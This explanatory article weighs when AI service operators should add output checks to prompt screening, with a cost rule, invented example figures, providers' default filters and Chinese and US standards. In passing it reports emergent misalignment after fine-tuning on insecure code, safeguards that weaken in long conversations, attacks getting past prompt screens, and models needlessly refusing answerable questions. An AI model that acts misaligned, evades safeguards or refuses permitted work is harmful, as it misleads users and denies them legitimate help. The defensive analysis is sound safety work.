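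Even two excellent checks would miss harm that arises only when someone combines several responses that are harmless on their own.

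## When is an output check indispensable?

An operator needs an output check when a harmful output would do serious damage and can't be predicted well enough from the prompt. If the operator already screens prompts, the value of adding an output check depends on how much harm the screening fails to prevent.

### A rule for deciding

Adding an output check pays if

harm rate among requests that pass the screen × share the check catches × cost of a harmful output > cost of running the check + cost of the harmless outputs it blocks

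Every term in the rule is an average per request that passes the screen. The harm rate is lower than the base rate because the screen has already stopped some of the harm. In the hypothetical service used earlier to explain precision and recall, the base rate was 0.5%, but only about 0.1% of the requests that passed ended in harm. An operator who used the base rate in the rule would overestimate the benefit of the check nearly fivefold.

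The share of harmful outputs that the check catches also has to be measured on requests that passed the prompt screen. If the screen and the check make the same mistakes, the check will catch a smaller share of the harmful outputs that get past the screen than of harmful outputs overall. The difference was small for ChatGPT Images 2.0 in standard mode, where the image layer caught 87% of all forbidden images and about 83% of those the prompt layer had missed.

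The next table applies the rule to three imaginary services, using invented figures. Each column covers 100,000 requests that passed a prompt screen.

| | Homework helper | Image service | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | 20 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Share the check catches | 60% | 80% | 30% |
| Cost of a harmful output | $5 | $20 | $200 |
| **Harm prevented** | **$60** | **$8,000** | **$120,000** |
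| Cost of running the check | $20 | $200 | $5,000 |
| Harmless outputs blocked | 500 | 1,990 | 19,600 |
| Cost of blocking one | $0.20 | $0.50 | $3 |
| **Total cost of the check** | **$120** | **$1,195** | **$63,800** |

For the homework helper, the check costs twice as much as the harm it prevents. The $5 figure is for a typical harmful output, assumed to be an overly gory passage in a history answer. But pupils also tell chatbots about their problems. If one of the 20 harmful outputs encouraged a child to self-harm, and the operator put the cost of that at $10,000, the check would prevent about $6,000 of harm and easily be worth adding.

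The image service should add the check unless its harm rate is much lower than assumed. The break-even point is about 75 harmful images per 100,000 requests (0.075%). A modern service with ordinary users could well be below that, since harmless prompts so rarely lead to harmful images.

For the coding agent, the value of an output check depends most on the share of harmful outputs it catches. With the other figures unchanged, the check must catch at least 16% of them to be worth using. The static analysers that Lunghi and colleagues tested caught 4% of insecure programs on one set of tasks and 94% on another, so an operator can't assume that an analyser will reach 16%.

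An operator can also check only some of the responses. Suppose half of the homework helper's harmful outputs are responses to the 1,000 prompts that scored just below the screen's threshold. Checking only those responses would prevent $30 of harm. The check would cost about $10 even if it blocked 5% of the harmless responses among them, ten times the rate assumed in the table.

The harm rate is hard to measure when it is low. If reviewers read 1,000 outputs and find none harmful, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. For the image service, reviewers would need to see about 4,000 harmless images in a row to be reasonably confident that its harm rate was below the break-even point.

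### When the prompt carries too little information

A screen reduces the harm rate by separating risky prompts from safe ones. If most of the remaining harm comes from prompts that look safe, a better screen will hardly help.

An output check is usually indispensable when the harm is in the output itself, such as a security flaw or a wrong dose. Even a poor check can be worthwhile, because the harm rate may be high. Every chatbot that Draelos and colleagues tested on medical questions gave unsafe answers at least 5% of the time. If an unsafe answer cost $100 on average, a check that caught only a fifth of them would prevent at least $1 of harm per answer, probably far more than the check would cost to run.

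The prompt also gives little information about material that the model gets from elsewhere, and some operators choose not to screen that material. AWS lets Bedrock customers limit the prompt check to the user's own words, leaving out search results and the conversation so far. This may avoid blocking a user because of an alarming word on a web page, but it makes the output check the first safeguard that could catch harm from the page.

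If a model is new or an operator has just fine-tuned it, nobody knows its harm rate yet. A rate measured before fine-tuning may be badly wrong afterward. For example, fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. An operator can run an output check from the start, use the results to help estimate the current rate, and then decide whether to keep the check.

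The filters can change too. AWS automatically updates the models behind its guardrails and advises customers to keep testing them. Google ties its adjustable filters to the model version, so a customer who moves to a newer Gemini model may also get a different filter.

Longer conversations are more likely to include a harmful reply. If each reply independently has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, a conversation with 50 replies has a 4.9% chance of containing at least one harmful reply. The true figure could be higher, since some models' safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on. An operator who cares about harm per user should therefore apply the rule to whole conversations.

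Finally, a harm rate measured on ordinary users doesn't apply to attackers. In Anthropic's 2025 test, an output check stopped most of the few attacks that got past the prompt screen. New ways of disguising attacks can also make a measured rate outdated. The US standards agency NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that it says supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems' security.

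### When the prompt screen is enough, or better

An output check adds little when the request is itself the violation. For example, an operator may want to refuse anyone who asks for sexual images of children. Blocking the prompt is then correct even if the model's output would have been safe.

Some harms are also easier to recognise in the prompt. For image models, Microsoft by default checks only the prompt for depictions of public figures, deceptive images of political candidates, and studio characters. Users usually ask for these by name, while recognising a face in a finished picture is harder. This approach is weaker when a user describes a person or character without naming them.

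An output check is of little use if it finishes too late to take the output back. In a live voice call, for example, the user may hear a dangerous sentence before the check is complete. A prompt screen acts in time, but for many services it is better to hold the output until it has been checked. A coding agent's operator can check each command before it runs, which would catch an unwanted deletion that the request gave no sign of.

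Developers can't depend on prompt screening or output checks once they have published a model's weights, the numbers that define it, because users can run the model without any filters. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) warns that developers then have very few ways to withdraw the model or stop others from modifying it.

Extremely severe harm can make many needless blocks acceptable, but it doesn't justify leaving out the output check, because under the rule above it also makes that check more valuable. If one request in a million got past the screen and led to $10 million of harm, a check that caught half of these cases would be worth $5 per request. Few checks cost close to that much. For weapons, an operator should normally use both a prompt screen and an output check.

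A prompt screen is most clearly enough on its own when the remaining harm is rare and mild. One example is a shop's chatbot that looks up opening hours and order numbers and can't write freely about anything else.

### What providers check by default

Cloud providers' default checks differ widely. Microsoft checks both prompts and outputs by default. Google leaves most of its filters off by default, according to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* and, for developers who use Gemini directly, Google's *Safety settings*. On Amazon Bedrock, the customer has to set up a guardrail first.

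| Service | Prompts | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, text models | Hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm, and attempts to get past the safeguards | The same four kinds of content, and copied text or code |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | Prohibited content, usually child sexual abuse material | Child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal data |
| Gemini API | Threats to child safety and other core harms | The same |
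| Amazon Bedrock | Whatever the customer chooses | Whatever the customer chooses |

Google's adjustable filters cover harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content. They are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, which Google attributes to "the model's inherent safety". In terms of the rule, Google is assuming that its models produce harmful output too rarely for another filter to be worthwhile for most customers. That may be right for a typical application, but the rate and severity of harm differ for a customer who serves children or attracts attackers. Google Cloud also sells Model Armor, which screens both prompts and responses, and lists cost and latency as its drawbacks.

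The Gemini API's filters also act only on the probability that content is unsafe, not on its severity. Google's example is that "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", although the second describes worse violence. This can lead to the wrong decision, because a 5% chance of usable weapons instructions is much worse than a 90% chance of an insult. Customers can partly compensate by setting a stricter threshold for dangerous content than for harassment. On Google Cloud, the default method for Gemini's adjustable filters uses both probability and severity.

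None of the default filters in the table checks for insecure code or wrong medical advice. Microsoft's default output filters mostly cover hate, sex, violence and self-harm, which the prompt often gives some warning of. Operators have to add their own checks for many of the harms that are hardest to predict from the prompt.

The filters may have other gaps. Microsoft trained and tested its text filters for the four main categories on eight languages, and warns that quality may vary in others. An operator working in another language would therefore have to measure what share of harmful outputs the filters catch. According to AWS's *Create your guardrail*, Bedrock's content filters skip the model's reasoning, so a service that displays this reasoning would show users text that these filters haven't checked.

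Developers' advice has changed as well. Anthropic's *Content moderation*, a guide from the time of its Claude 3 models, recommends screening users' messages with a small model, partly to save the cost of running the main one. It also recommends checking responses, but mainly to see whether the model has revealed the operator's instructions. Anthropic's newer safeguards against weapons-related requests evaluate the prompt and the response together.

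### What official standards ask for

China has the most detailed standard considered here, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers services that provide generated text, images, audio or video to the public. The Administration classes it as recommended, but it also supports the official process for companies to register their services.

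The standard requires providers to check what users type, with keywords, classifiers or other means, and to announce that they will suspend service to people who repeatedly enter illegal or "unhealthy" material. Its main requirement for outputs is a test in which at least 90% of sampled outputs must be free of 31 listed risks, from discrimination and privacy violations to incitement to overthrow the socialist system.

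That test concerns the model's original output, before any other processing, so a provider can't pass it by adding an output filter to an unsafe model. The 90% isn't an estimate of safety in normal use, because the questions are meant to cover every listed risk. The assessment method calls for at least 1,000 questions, drawn from a bank of at least 2,000 that the provider updates monthly.

When a model runs on the user's own device, the standard explicitly requires the service to continuously check outputs with keyword lists or similar technology, and to update the lists when the device is online. This makes sense because a provider can't easily monitor an offline device, although keyword lists would miss most wrong advice.

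The standard also limits needless refusals, which safety rules often ignore. In its reference test, a model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The questions it ought to answer must include some about China's political system, ethnic groups and history. A cautious company might otherwise make its model refuse almost all questions on these subjects. The provider must reassess the model's safety after an important update.

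It isn't clear how strictly the authorities apply these measures. The introduction to the English translation, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, questions whether the more stringent ones are enforceable when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

In its Generative AI Profile, a voluntary guide from July 2024, the US agency NIST suggests content filters that flag problematic inputs and outputs. It separately advises organisations to analyse outputs for harmful content and possible misinformation. It also advises them to reassess a model's risks after fine-tuning it or connecting it to a source of documents. After either change, an old harm rate may no longer apply.

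NIST's guidance on misuse similarly suggests that developers block, modify or limit both unsafe queries and unsafe responses. Because some safeguards work much better than others, it says developers should rely on them only as far as the evidence supports. In August 2026, NIST still described this guidance as a draft and was also developing security controls for AI systems, including assistants built on language models. Neither the profile nor the draft requires companies to run a prompt screen or an output check.
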